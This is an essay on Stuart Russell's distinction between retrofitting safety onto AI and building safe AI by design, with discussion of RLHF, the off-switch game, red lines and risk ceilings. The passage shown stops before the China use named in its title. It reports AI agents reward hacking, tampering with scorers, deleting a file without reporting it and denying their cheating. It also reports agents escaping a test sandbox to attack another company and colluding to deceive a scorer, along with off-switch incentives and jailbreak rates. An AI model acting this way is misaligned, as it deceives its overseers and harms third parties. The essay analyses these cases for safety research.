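# "Make AI safe" versus "make safe AI": Stuart Russell's distinction and its use in China

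## Where the distinction came from, up to 2023

To "make AI safe" means building a capable AI system first and then reducing its unacceptable behaviour with further training, filters or patches. To "make safe AI" means building a system that is safe because of how it is constructed, so that its developers can argue that it is safe before releasing it. Stuart Russell, professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, had drawn the contrast in these words by the end of 2023. He thinks the leading AI companies do the first and should do the second. The first approach can be called "retrofitting" and the second "safe by design".

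The idea is several years older than the slogan. Russell developed it in response to an earlier picture of AI, in which people give a machine a goal and the machine pursues it, and only later applied it to chatbots. But the slogan is mostly about chatbots, so it helps to know first how they work.

### Large language models and their guardrails

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train further to be useful. In written testimony for a US Senate hearing in July 2023, Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, explained the prediction by starting with a crude model that counts how often pairs of words occur. "Happy birthday" is common, for example, and "happy under" is rare. Text generated from those counts doesn't look much like English. A model that uses the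 three preceding words produces fairly grammatical text, though it wanders. The ChatGPT of early 2023 used the preceding 3,000 words, and its output was extraordinarily coherent. It made its predictions with a circuit containing 175 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training had set through an enormous series of tiny adjustments.

Two more phases followed. In the first, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paid people to hold many thousands of conversations in pairs, with one person asking questions and the other playing a helpful machine. Training on these transcripts made the model behave like a conversation partner. The second was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which thousands of people ranked answers for accuracy, politeness and avoidance of improper topics. The system derived a quality score from these rankings and was trained further to produce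 answers that scored higher. Russell told the senators that without RLHF, ChatGPT would be prone to racist remarks, advice on suicide and help with bioweapons. RLHF reduced such answers, "although not to zero". Anthropic, a rival company, used a variant called constitutional AI, in which the model ranks and critiques its own outputs against a list of written principles.

"Guardrail" is the everyday word for any filter, rule or trained refusal that developers add to a model to block unwanted outputs. Guardrails come after the prediction phase, which has already produced most of what the system can do, including dangerous knowledge.

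They are also added to a system that its makers do not understand. People can observe an LLM's behaviour and print out all its parameters, but they cannot explain its workings well enough to predict what it will do. Russell contrasted this with most of the earlier history of AI, when researchers broke intelligence into components, worked out the mathematics of each, and could usually tell in advance whether a design change would help. He acknowledged the hundreds of papers that study the insides of LLMs, and compared that work to neuroscience with better instruments.

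Russell worries most about opacity when it hides a system's goals. People write to persuade, to sell, or to get someone to marry them. A system that learns to imitate their writing may pick up these goals too, and nobody can inspect the system and list them. Russell's example was "Sydney", the early GPT-4 chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which spent pages telling the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five prompts and then wiping the model's memory of them. This was a clear retrofit, since it stopped the long conversations in which the behaviour appeared but did not remove the cause, whatever that was.

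### The standard model, and what Russell wanted instead

Russell had earlier criticised what he calls the standard model of AI. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) traced it to a definition the field borrowed from philosophy and economics, under which a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its goals. People supply the objective and the machine pursues it. For example, a route-finder is given a destination and a cost function to minimise, and a reinforcement learning system is given a numerical reward to maximise. Control theory, statistics and economics use the same approach, and it has worked very well.

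Russell nonetheless called it "a mistake", because it needs an objective that is complete and correct. In chess that is easy, because the objective is checkmate. Outside games, people leave things out of the objective, and a more capable machine pursues the flawed objective more effectively, with worse results. This is the King Midas problem, named after the king who got exactly what he asked for. Russell's everyday example is social media, where companies set recommendation algorithms to maximise clicks and the algorithms, on his account, learned to change users into people whose clicks are easier to predict. The support for that claim is theory and simulation. Russell complained that the companies' secrecy had ruled out the large experiments that would test it.

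A fixed objective also makes a machine hard to stop, even if nobody programs in a survival instinct. As Russell put it in 2016, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, so a machine whose only objective is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch.

In Russell's replacement, the machine still works for human objectives but is uncertain what they are. It has to learn about them from people's choices, requests, commands and even inaction. The formal version is an "assistance game" between a human and a robot. Only the human knows what counts as a good outcome, but both receive the same payoff. The robot starts with a probability distribution over what the human might want and updates it as the two interact.

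The robot's uncertainty about the objective affects its behaviour only if the robot can learn more about that objective. Otherwise, it would act exactly as if its objective were the average of all the possible ones. A person reaching for the off switch gives the robot information about the objective.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, turned that last point into a small mathematical model. A robot is considering an action. It can act at once, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

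Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −15 with probability 0.4, and only the human, not the robot, knows which.

| Robot's choice | Expected value to the human |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for the human's decision | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Waiting is better by 6, because the human allows the good action and vetoes the bad one. The robot defers even though no rule requires it to obey, because deferring is the best way to achieve its objective.

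Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The benefit depends on the veto carrying information about the action. If the switch went off at random, waiting in this example would be worth 0 again.

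So a lot depends on the human judging correctly. If the human is wrong with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 12*e*, which is 3 if the human errs a quarter of the time and 0 if the human guesses at random. That leaves a fair amount of room for human error, but only because the robot had no idea whether to act. If the robot is more confident, with a 0.9 chance of +10 and a 0.1 chance of −15, acting at once is worth 7.5 and a perfect veto raises that only to 9. The robot then does better to ignore the switch if the human errs more than one time in seven.

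Sometimes that is the right answer. The paper's own example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where giving the passenger a big red off switch would be irresponsible. For a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived the trade-off exactly:

incentive to wait = σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's belief, *r* is how steeply the human's willingness to allow the action rises with its true value, and *c* is the chance that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is uncertain, and less when it is confident and the human is unreliable. A robot that is certain of the objective will defer only to a human who never errs.

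Designers cannot fix this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot with too much doubt is useless, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The game also treats the switch as the only source of information about the objective. A robot with another source may have reason to disable the switch, learn from that source, and decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any pattern of belief and any pattern of human error, arguing that the original's bell curve and simple model of mistakes were typically unrealistic.

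Still, this is what Russell means by safety from construction. The deference follows from the design, one can prove it from stated assumptions before building anything, and anyone who doubts the proof knows which assumption to challenge. But no product yet works this way, and Russell wrote in a footnote to the Senate testimony that the technology was "far from sufficiently well developed" for regulators to demand it. In his view, LLMs had meanwhile made the problem worse, since with the standard model people at least know what objective they put in.

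### How the wording arose

In May 2023, Russell had most of the idea but not yet the slogan. In his slides *Safe AI*, Russell (2023) doubted that black-box AI could support the assurance that society requires. He proposed "well-founded AI", built from well-defined components so that engineers can derive the behaviour of the whole system from its parts.

Russell drew the contrast more clearly at the Senate hearing on 25 July 2023. He described RLHF and constitutional AI as methods for "improving safety after the fact" and judged them "highly porous": if they were nuclear reactors, they would leak continuously and explode often. He then listed research on systems that are "safe by design", but the first item again includes RLHF and constitutional AI, so he had not quite settled where one approach ended and the other began. A footnote partly explains the overlap, since RLHF is a special case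 of an assistance game and both infer what people want from what they do. But the off-switch result also needs a machine that stays uncertain about what people want and treats a veto as evidence, and ranking a chatbot's answers does not guarantee that.

Fortune (2023) reported in September that Russell was proposing "red lines", behaviours that governments would forbid to AI systems. In October he helped convene Chinese and Western scientists at Ditchley Park in England. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), published by CHAI, his research centre at Berkeley, reports that they jointly called for research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks. At the start of November the British government held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries signed a declaration affirming "the need for the safe development of AI".

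Russell's article "Make AI safe or make safe AI?" begins from that declaration and argues that developers still approach safety the wrong way. It cites Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had told the Financial Times, "The vision is to make AGI, figure out how to make it safe", and put working out the benefits last. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people in all areas.) Russell called this "precisely backwards" and said it perfectly described how most leading AI companies treat safety.

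The thesis is that companies rely on "after-the-fact attempts to reduce unacceptable behavior", which do not work, partly because nobody understands how the systems produce their behaviour. On this view, RLHF now clearly counts as trying to "make AI safe", because it makes bad answers rarer but supports no high-confidence statement about any of them. Developers should instead be able to say with high confidence that a system will not do certain harmful things, and support that claim with formal arguments. Regulation can push them to do so by requiring proof.

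Circulating copies of the article do not include a date of first publication, but it must be later than the Bletchley declaration. The slogan does not appear in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), which he submitted to a Senate forum on 6 December and which covers much of the same material. The earliest securely dated use of the slogan is the title of a London Futurists podcast episode from 27 December 2023, *Don't try to make AI safe; instead, make safe AI*. The article therefore most likely dates from late 2023, but early 2024 is possible.

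The fullest copy of Russell's article is in *Red Lines* (2025), a blog post that inserts hostile comments between his sentences and sets the article in white to distinguish it. A plain-text copy loses the colour and the two run together, so quoting from it requires care. A Mashable article, which survives as Creative Collaboration's *‘AI red lines’ campaign launches at U.N. Here’s what they might be* (2025), attributes several of the central sentences to Russell.

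The blogger makes an argument worth answering, which is that nobody set out to make safe aircraft; people first learned to fly, and safety came later, after many pilots had died. OpenAI later defended its own practice on similar grounds, as "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". MIRI, a research institute that opposes building superintelligence with present methods, quotes that line in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* and replies that if the technology might kill everyone, developers should wait until they know how to build it without doing so.

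The blogger notes that the Wright brothers distrusted the published figures for wings and built a wind tunnel to get their own, which weakens the aircraft example. The brothers understood the parts before they trusted the whole aircraft, and Russell says LLM developers cannot do this. The objection still has some force, because Russell conceded in his July testimony that nobody yet had the technical understanding to write a standard safe design for AI, as exists for nuclear power stations. He was asking companies to hold back systems they could already build in favour of a kind they could not yet build, which is reasonable only if retrofitting really is as bad as he says.

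## Russell's case that retrofitting fails, and how it has held up

Russell's argument against retrofitting is short enough to write out in full. Taken mostly from the article reproduced in *Red Lines*, it goes:

1. Developers do not understand how an LLM produces its behaviour.
2. They therefore cannot ensure that its behaviour meets a given constraint, except in trivial ways.
3. Further training makes unacceptable outputs rarer but does not rule them out.
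4. So nobody can say with high confidence that the system is safe.

Steps 1 and 3 are empirical claims, which new research could overturn. Steps 2 and 4 are inferences.

The inference in step 2 holds because an LLM has too many possible inputs to check. To guarantee that a system never does something, a developer must either check every input or reason from how the system works. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of just twenty pieces, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The developer must therefore reason from how the system works, which is impossible if nobody understands it. The trivial exceptions are things like a filter that deletes a particular phrase from every output, which works whatever the model does.

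Step 4 is weaker, because frequencies sometimes do support high-confidence statements. Regulators approve medicines on the strength of trials, often when nobody fully knows how the drug works, and in his article Russell accepts this as a kind of proof, so long as the people in the trial resemble the people who will take the drug. So the argument also needs the premise that the situations in which developers test an LLM do not closely enough resemble those in which it will be used. Russell gave a reason to believe this in a question session in January 2026, which Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026) summarises. Malicious users search for the weak points in an AI system, whereas earthquakes don't search for the weak point in a building.

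The conclusion is also only about what people can know. An LLM could behave perfectly for ever even if nobody could show in advance that it would. Russell often makes the stronger claim that retrofitting does not work. The article says there is "ample evidence that this approach does not work", and Russell (2024), in *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, called the whole project "hopeless", comparing it to being asked to make safe whatever comes out of an alien spaceship. The evidence since then bears very differently on this claim and on the weaker one that nobody can vouch for these systems.

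### Two failures from 2023

Russell's article gives one example of a guardrail failing. When users asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word many times, it reproduced large amounts of its training data, which OpenAI had trained it not to do. The request looks harmless, so developers would probably not have thought to train against it. They can easily block that kind of request once someone has reported it, but the memorised text stays in the model's parameters, where another odd request may reach it.

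Russell's other example, in the slides from May 2023, is a game of Go between Kellin Pelrine, an amateur rated about 2300, and JBXKata005, a program rated about 5200. The human champion was rated about 3800. Under the usual Elo formula, a gap of 2,900 points gives the weaker player roughly one chance in 18 million. Pelrine won even though he gave the program a nine-stone handicap, the sort of head start a teacher gives a beginner. Programs of this type misjudge large groups of stones that form a ring, and a person who knows this can surround the ring and capture it. Researchers had found the weakness by training a second program to look for one.

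The rating was correct as a measure of average strength against ordinary opponents, and the program would easily beat almost anyone who played normal Go against it. Pelrine was not playing normal Go. His win supports the extra premise that a system can have an excellent record in testing and still have a weakness that an amateur can exploit. It is no evidence about RLHF, because a Go program is not an LLM and nobody had added guardrails to this one.

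### Giant birds and early aircraft

Russell's best-known illustration is a joke history of aviation, which he told at length in the 2024 talk. In it, Orville Wright flies a few hundred yards in 1903, but people who breed larger and larger birds overtake the aeroplane. Once the birds' wingspans reach 150 or 200 feet, they can carry passengers, and investors abandon machines. The breeders then ask the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to certify the birds. The FAA replies that in every test the birds ate the passengers or dropped them in the ocean, and tells the breeders to come back with proof of safety. The breeders instead lobby Congress and get rid of the regulations.

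In Russell's analogy, breeding birds stands for training an AI system. A breeder can select for size and strength over many generations without learning how a bird decides what to eat, and a developer can likewise adjust billions of parameters until the outputs improve. Russell uses the analogy to answer a complaint he hears from companies that a rule requiring high-confidence safety statements is unfair because nobody could comply with it. He replies that the companies chose a technology about which nobody can make such statements, so the difficulty is their responsibility.

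People trust animals whose brains they don't understand, which weakens the comparison. Riders put children on horses because they have long experience of how horses behave. A breed of bird that had safely carried ten million passengers would probably get its certificate. The birds in the story fail certification because of their safety record, and their opacity only explains why the breeders can't fix them.

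The blogger in *Red Lines* objects that in the real history of aviation, flight came first and safety later. The blogger thinks fusion reactors are in the same position today. Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the textbook, holds a related view about capability. By Russell's account, Norvig thinks the field already has the basic template for AGI, as the Wright brothers had for an aeroplane. If so, today's LLMs are like early aeroplanes, and the sensible thing is to keep improving them. Russell disagrees and thinks LLMs may be a detour.

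Norvig's side of that has held up better than Russell's. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes an apparent acceleration in AI progress that was already very fast. But a template that works for improving capability can still be a bad one for assuring safety. Aircraft became safe because investigators could usually trace a crash to a cracked part, a misread instrument or a bad procedure, and engineers could then change it and predict the effect. The history therefore supports building first only where people can survive failures and learn their causes. Russell doubts that people can learn the causes of LLMs' failures. Chambers (2024), in *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know*, reported that at a Paris event in July 2024 he ended by admitting, "I don't know how you stop these things from misbehaving."

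### How often current models misbehave

By December 2026, far better measurements were available than Russell had in 2023. The security company Gray Swan publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test for "reward hacking", or cheating on a task to pass a check or reach a goal. Gray Swan tested 20 models as agents, meaning LLMs that carry out a task in several steps using tools. It ran them through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each model cheated.

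*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared file store, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

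| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

With so few runs, the margins of error are large. Claude Opus 5.5's true rate could plausibly lie between 1.2% and 7.8%, so the order of neighbouring models means little. But the highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest, a gap too large for the margins of error to explain. All these systems are LLMs and opaque in Russell's sense. If retrofitting did not work, it would be odd for some companies to be so much better at it than others, or for Anthropic's rate to fall from 14.1% to 4.1% between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Taken literally, Russell's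 claim that retrofitting does not work is false.

Russell's claim that retrofitting only makes bad behaviour rarer looks much stronger. No model in the table scored zero. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the UK's AI Security Institute had caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

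In an experiment from the same month, instructions made cheating less frequent but did not stop it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. Kouremetis then told the models to solve the tasks legitimately, and in the harshest version listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed tasks by cheating, the warnings made four models cheat more, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's infrastructure. Instructions are the easiest guardrail to add, so this is not the best that retrofitting can do. Still, the shift matters, because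 a developer who had watched only for web searches would have thought the problem nearly solved.

Further training can also introduce problems. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers now rely more on reinforcement learning to teach models complex tasks, and that models trained this way can learn unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Developers use this training to improve capability, but it comes at the same late stage as much of the safety training and can undermine it.

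### Safeguards against misuse

When a model cheats, no one has asked it to. Guardrails mostly address a different problem, which is people asking for help with something harmful. Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt gets past the guardrails. For chemical weapons, it is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it is 2.9% and 6.2%, respectively.

Even these small success rates matter because attackers can try again. If each attempt at GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker who made fifty attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker may learn from each failure or may keep making a request that the safeguards consistently block. Faisal reports Gray Swan's finding that these safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

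Gray Swan also pays members of the public to attack anonymous models. In the contest of November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and got past the guardrails 157,308 times (2.8%). The rate ranged from 0.3% for the hardest model to 11.4% for the easiest. About three-quarters of the participants never succeeded, so the guardrails do stop most people. In a spring 2025 contest that the company ran with the UK institute, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts (3.4%). Both contests show that a large enough crowd can still succeed thousands of times, but they used different models and targets, so the similar rates do not rule out improvement.

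Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, monitors a wider range of companies. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* presents its first report, which covered 15 leading developers in the third quarter of 2025. Only 40% of models scored above 80 on its test of safeguards, and 20% scored below 60. On a test of honesty, which Concordia AI treats as an early warning of loss of control, only four models scored above 80 and 30% scored below 50. Its 2026 monitoring found that safeguards against misuse had improved while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This is roughly what one would expect if retrofitting works best on behaviour that developers can easily list and recognise, such as answering a request for a weapon recipe, and less well on behaviour that is harder to recognise, such as a model's tendency to mislead its developers.

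The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Yoshua Bengio and written by more than 100 experts, reached a similar conclusion about current methods. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* says it found that technical safeguards are improving but have significant limitations, especially for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*, no combination of current methods eliminates failures entirely.

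Developers respond by using several safeguards at once, a strategy called defence in depth, as the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes. If a trained refusal and a separate filter each miss 1% of attacks, and their misses are unrelated, only one attack in 10,000 gets past both. But the second layer adds nothing against a trick that fools both. Nuclear engineers face the same problem. Russell's article gives the example of two tubes made by one manufacturer, which a regulator should not assume will fail independently. It is much harder to tell whether two layers share a weakness when the systems are opaque.

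### Do low rates carry over?

A cheating rate of 0.8% would support a high-confidence statement if it held outside the test. The best evidence that it may not is Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), which reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did so when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's attempt, 34% still cheated. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with no teammates' submissions to copy, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

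So the rate depends on the situation as well as the model, and can vary greatly. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A test of only the agents without cheating neighbours would have missed the higher rate.

Something similar had already happened outside a controlled experiment. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

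Cotra also suggests that companies may have trained their models to do well on safety tests without changing much else. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to prevent this, which helps with memorised answers but not with a model that has learned what tests generally look like. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the 2026 report includes a milder concern, that tests before release do not always predict behaviour in the real world.

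Russell said something close to this in 2023, and the evidence for it is now much better. The low rates show that companies can make the behavior less frequent, which he had already granted. They would refute him only if they stayed low when the surroundings changed, and Vaid's results suggest that nobody should assume they would.

### Could developers open the opaque system?

Russell's argument starts from the premise that developers do not understand how an LLM produces its behaviour. Researchers in interpretability, who study what happens inside neural networks, hope to change that. If they succeed, the rest of his argument will fail. This could be the most damaging objection to his case, because nothing in his reasoning implies that a trained network must stay opaque.

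Interpretability research has not yet answered Russell's objection. heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* lists insufficient research into how models function among that report's reasons why the risks remain difficult to manage. A detector that reads a model's internal activity and catches 99% of lies would be very useful, but it would be another safeguard that sometimes fails, and an attacker could look for the 1% it misses. To answer Russell, researchers would have to understand a behaviour well enough to establish when it *cannot* occur, including on inputs nobody has tried. A developer who could do that for an LLM would have something close to safe AI by Russell's own standard, even though the system began as a giant black box.

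Safety work early in training also makes it hard to say where retrofitting ends. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes developers adding protections throughout a system's life, from training to filters at release and tracking afterwards. If a company removes dangerous material before training begins, it is odd to call that an after-the-fact fix. Russell's own Senate testimony classed RLHF as "safe by design", so he too has treated some safety work done during training as more than a retrofit.

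The difficulty goes away if the test is what developers can argue about a system's safety, regardless of when they did the safety work. Suppose a company keeps all text about a certain poison out of the training data. The way it built the model then gives it a reason to expect the model not to know the recipe. This is better than training the model to refuse, which leaves the knowledge in place. But a capable model may still work out the recipe from ordinary chemistry, and ruling that out requires knowing how the model reasons. Early safety work can therefore move a system some way towards Russell's ideal without reaching it.

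### How safe is safe enough?

A company might fairly say that it should not have to provide certainty about chatbots, since nobody demands it from cars or surgeons. Faisal quotes Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, describing a modest aim when discussing the tracker: "You want to know there is reasonable alignment in there by default."

Russell mostly agrees that the standard should vary. In the January 2026 session, according to Stellar Moments, he suggested that an AI system impersonating a human once a month might be acceptable, while the tolerable chance of human extinction might be one in 100 million a year. For the first kind of harm, retrofitting can be good enough. A coding agent that cuts a corner in 0.8% of tasks may be better to work with than many people, provided someone reviews its work. Users can also see the failures and complain about them. Reward Hacking in the Wild's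 *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collected 3,607 such complaints from public posts. The complaints are unverified, and an LLM sorted them, rating 79% as negligible or minor and only 3.4% as severe.

For the second kind, measured frequencies are almost no help, since no practical amount of testing could confirm a number that small. Companies have turned to informed judgement instead. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, was starting to receive access like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. This is better than taking the company's word, and it may be the best assurance available for systems that already exist. It does not by itself produce the confident statement Russell wants, because evaluators can only report what they find. METR had already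 examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that spring, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to begin running on their own without human knowledge.

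## What building safe AI would require

Evaluators such as METR look for problems in systems that companies have already built. Russell would instead require the developer to show a regulator, before releasing a system, that it will not do certain clearly defined things.

### Red lines

In the article reproduced in *Red Lines*, Russell calls words like "safety" and "harm" too vague to regulate with. He proposes forbidding specific behaviours that are obviously unacceptable, rather than requiring proof that a system is safe in general. A behavioural red line is a clearly defined behaviour that an AI system must never show, whatever its user intends.

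Red lines for uses, by contrast, restrict what people do with AI. Russell's examples are the limits on face recognition and social scoring in the European Union's AI Act, and OpenAI's rule against using ChatGPT to write malware. Crossing these lines requires someone to intend the misuse. But when a chatbot tells a user that a real person committed a crime that never happened, the user may have asked an innocent question, and only the developer could have prevented the answer.

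In his Senate statement of December 2023, Russell gave examples of behavioural red lines for an AI system, such as copying itself, breaking into other computers, divulging classified information and defaming real people. A system that crossed one would have to leave the market immediately. For open-source systems this would apply to every copy, so each copy would have to register itself and contain code that lets a regulator shut it down. The same statement calls it "trivially easy" to strip the guardrails from open-source models, and the shutdown code seems no harder to remove. Russell's answer is to put the check in the hardware. In Whitworth's 2025 interview with him, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, he said his best bet was chips that verify that software is safe before running it, though he expects these to be difficult to build.

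A good red line must be clear enough for an engineer, or an algorithm, to tell whether a system has crossed it. A developer can then, in principle, prove that the system will never cross it on any sequence of inputs, and a critic can refute that claim with one counterexample. A monitor can also watch for violations after release. Russell wants the line to seem obviously reasonable to ordinary people, because governments need public support to enforce it. He also expects the most useful lines to be ones that a simple output filter can't enforce, because part of his aim is to make developers learn to predict and control what they build.

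Russell's examples meet these tests unevenly. Self-replication meets them best, because software can detect when a system copies its parameters to an unauthorised machine. Classified information is harder, because a company cannot check outputs against documents it is not allowed to read. Defamation is harder still, because whether a statement about someone is false depends on facts outside the system. He accepts that an exact definition may catch only some of what a reasonable person would call a violation, and that a system could respect every red line and still do harm.

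When the rule applies also matters. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face plainly crossed the line against breaking into other computers, but they did so during a test, so a rule that applies only at release would not have stopped them.

### Certify or slow down

Russell would regulate AI like aircraft and medicines, which nobody may sell until a regulator has approved them. He has also argued that strict rules protect the industry. In ITU's *AI Governance Day*, a record of a 2024 United Nations event, he said that Chernobyl happened despite great effort on safety and "ended up wiping out the global nuclear industry".

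In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). According to InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), Russell objected in the Guardian that a new aircraft enters service when it has passed its tests, even if that takes more than a year. Slowing down provides extra time but doesn't ensure that it is enough. Russell did find some common ground with Amodei, who also wrote that models reaching a given level of capability should need safety certificates. *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent modern neural networks, wants an approval system like that of the US Food and Drug Administration.

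Russell is right that a fixed delay doesn't guarantee safety, but a slowdown might give researchers time to discover how to test AI for it. Aircraft certification works because engineers already know which tests to run, and the equivalent tests for AI have yet to be discovered.

### How small a risk, and how to show it

Russell derives his ceiling on the risk of human extinction, one in 100 million a year, from nuclear power. He told Whitworth that if one in ten million is acceptable for a meltdown, extinction has to be ten to a hundred times less likely. In the Guardian article he applied the same ceiling to losing control of superintelligent systems, and contrasted it with the risk of one in ten or one in five that he says some chief executives estimate. Those estimates are not annual rates, so the comparison is a little unfair. But even a 10% risk spread evenly over fifty years comes to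 0.2% a year, which is 200,000 times the ceiling. He wants governments to set a ceiling "for each type of consequence", as he told NDTV.

Nuclear operators use fault trees to argue that they meet such targets. An engineer starts from the event to avoid, such as damage to the reactor core, and works back through the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it, giving each a probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the core overheats only if two safety parts fail in the same year, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing that year. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 1/10,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100 million, which is Russell's ceiling. If a flood or a bad batch of steel sometimes disables both parts together, the chance can be much higher.

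| Share of failures that hit both parts at once | Chance that both fail in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.01% | about 1 in 50 million |
| 1% | about 1 in a million |
| 10% | about 1 in 100,000 |

At 1%, the risk is a hundred times the ceiling, even though each part is as reliable as before. Adding a third part barely helps if the same flood would reach it. The fault tree is attractive because it makes the assumption of independence explicit, so a regulator can challenge it. For an LLM and a safety filter trained on similar text, nobody knows which row of the table applies.

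A developer might prefer to skip the theory and run tests. If a system fails with probability *p* per trial, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 100 million, *n* must be large enough to bring that chance down to 5% when *p* is exactly at the ceiling:

*n* ≈ ln(20) ÷ 0.00000001 ≈ 300 million

The risk ceiling is annual, so each trial is a year of operation. To show through testing that its system meets the ceiling, a company would need to run something like a million copies for 300 years without a failure. Even then, the trials wouldn't be independent, because the copies would share the same parameters and therefore the same weaknesses.

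*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper with Russell among its 17 authors, gives a gentler example. If a driverless car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. By the formula above, "probably" means 63%. The inference also holds only while the roads stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars as they get used to sharing the road with them. The paper bases its case for theory on civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper understanding of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% a decade.

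### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an alternative with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, including what the developers are unsure about. A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then proves that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes, or at least gives a sound upper limit on the probability that it fails to.

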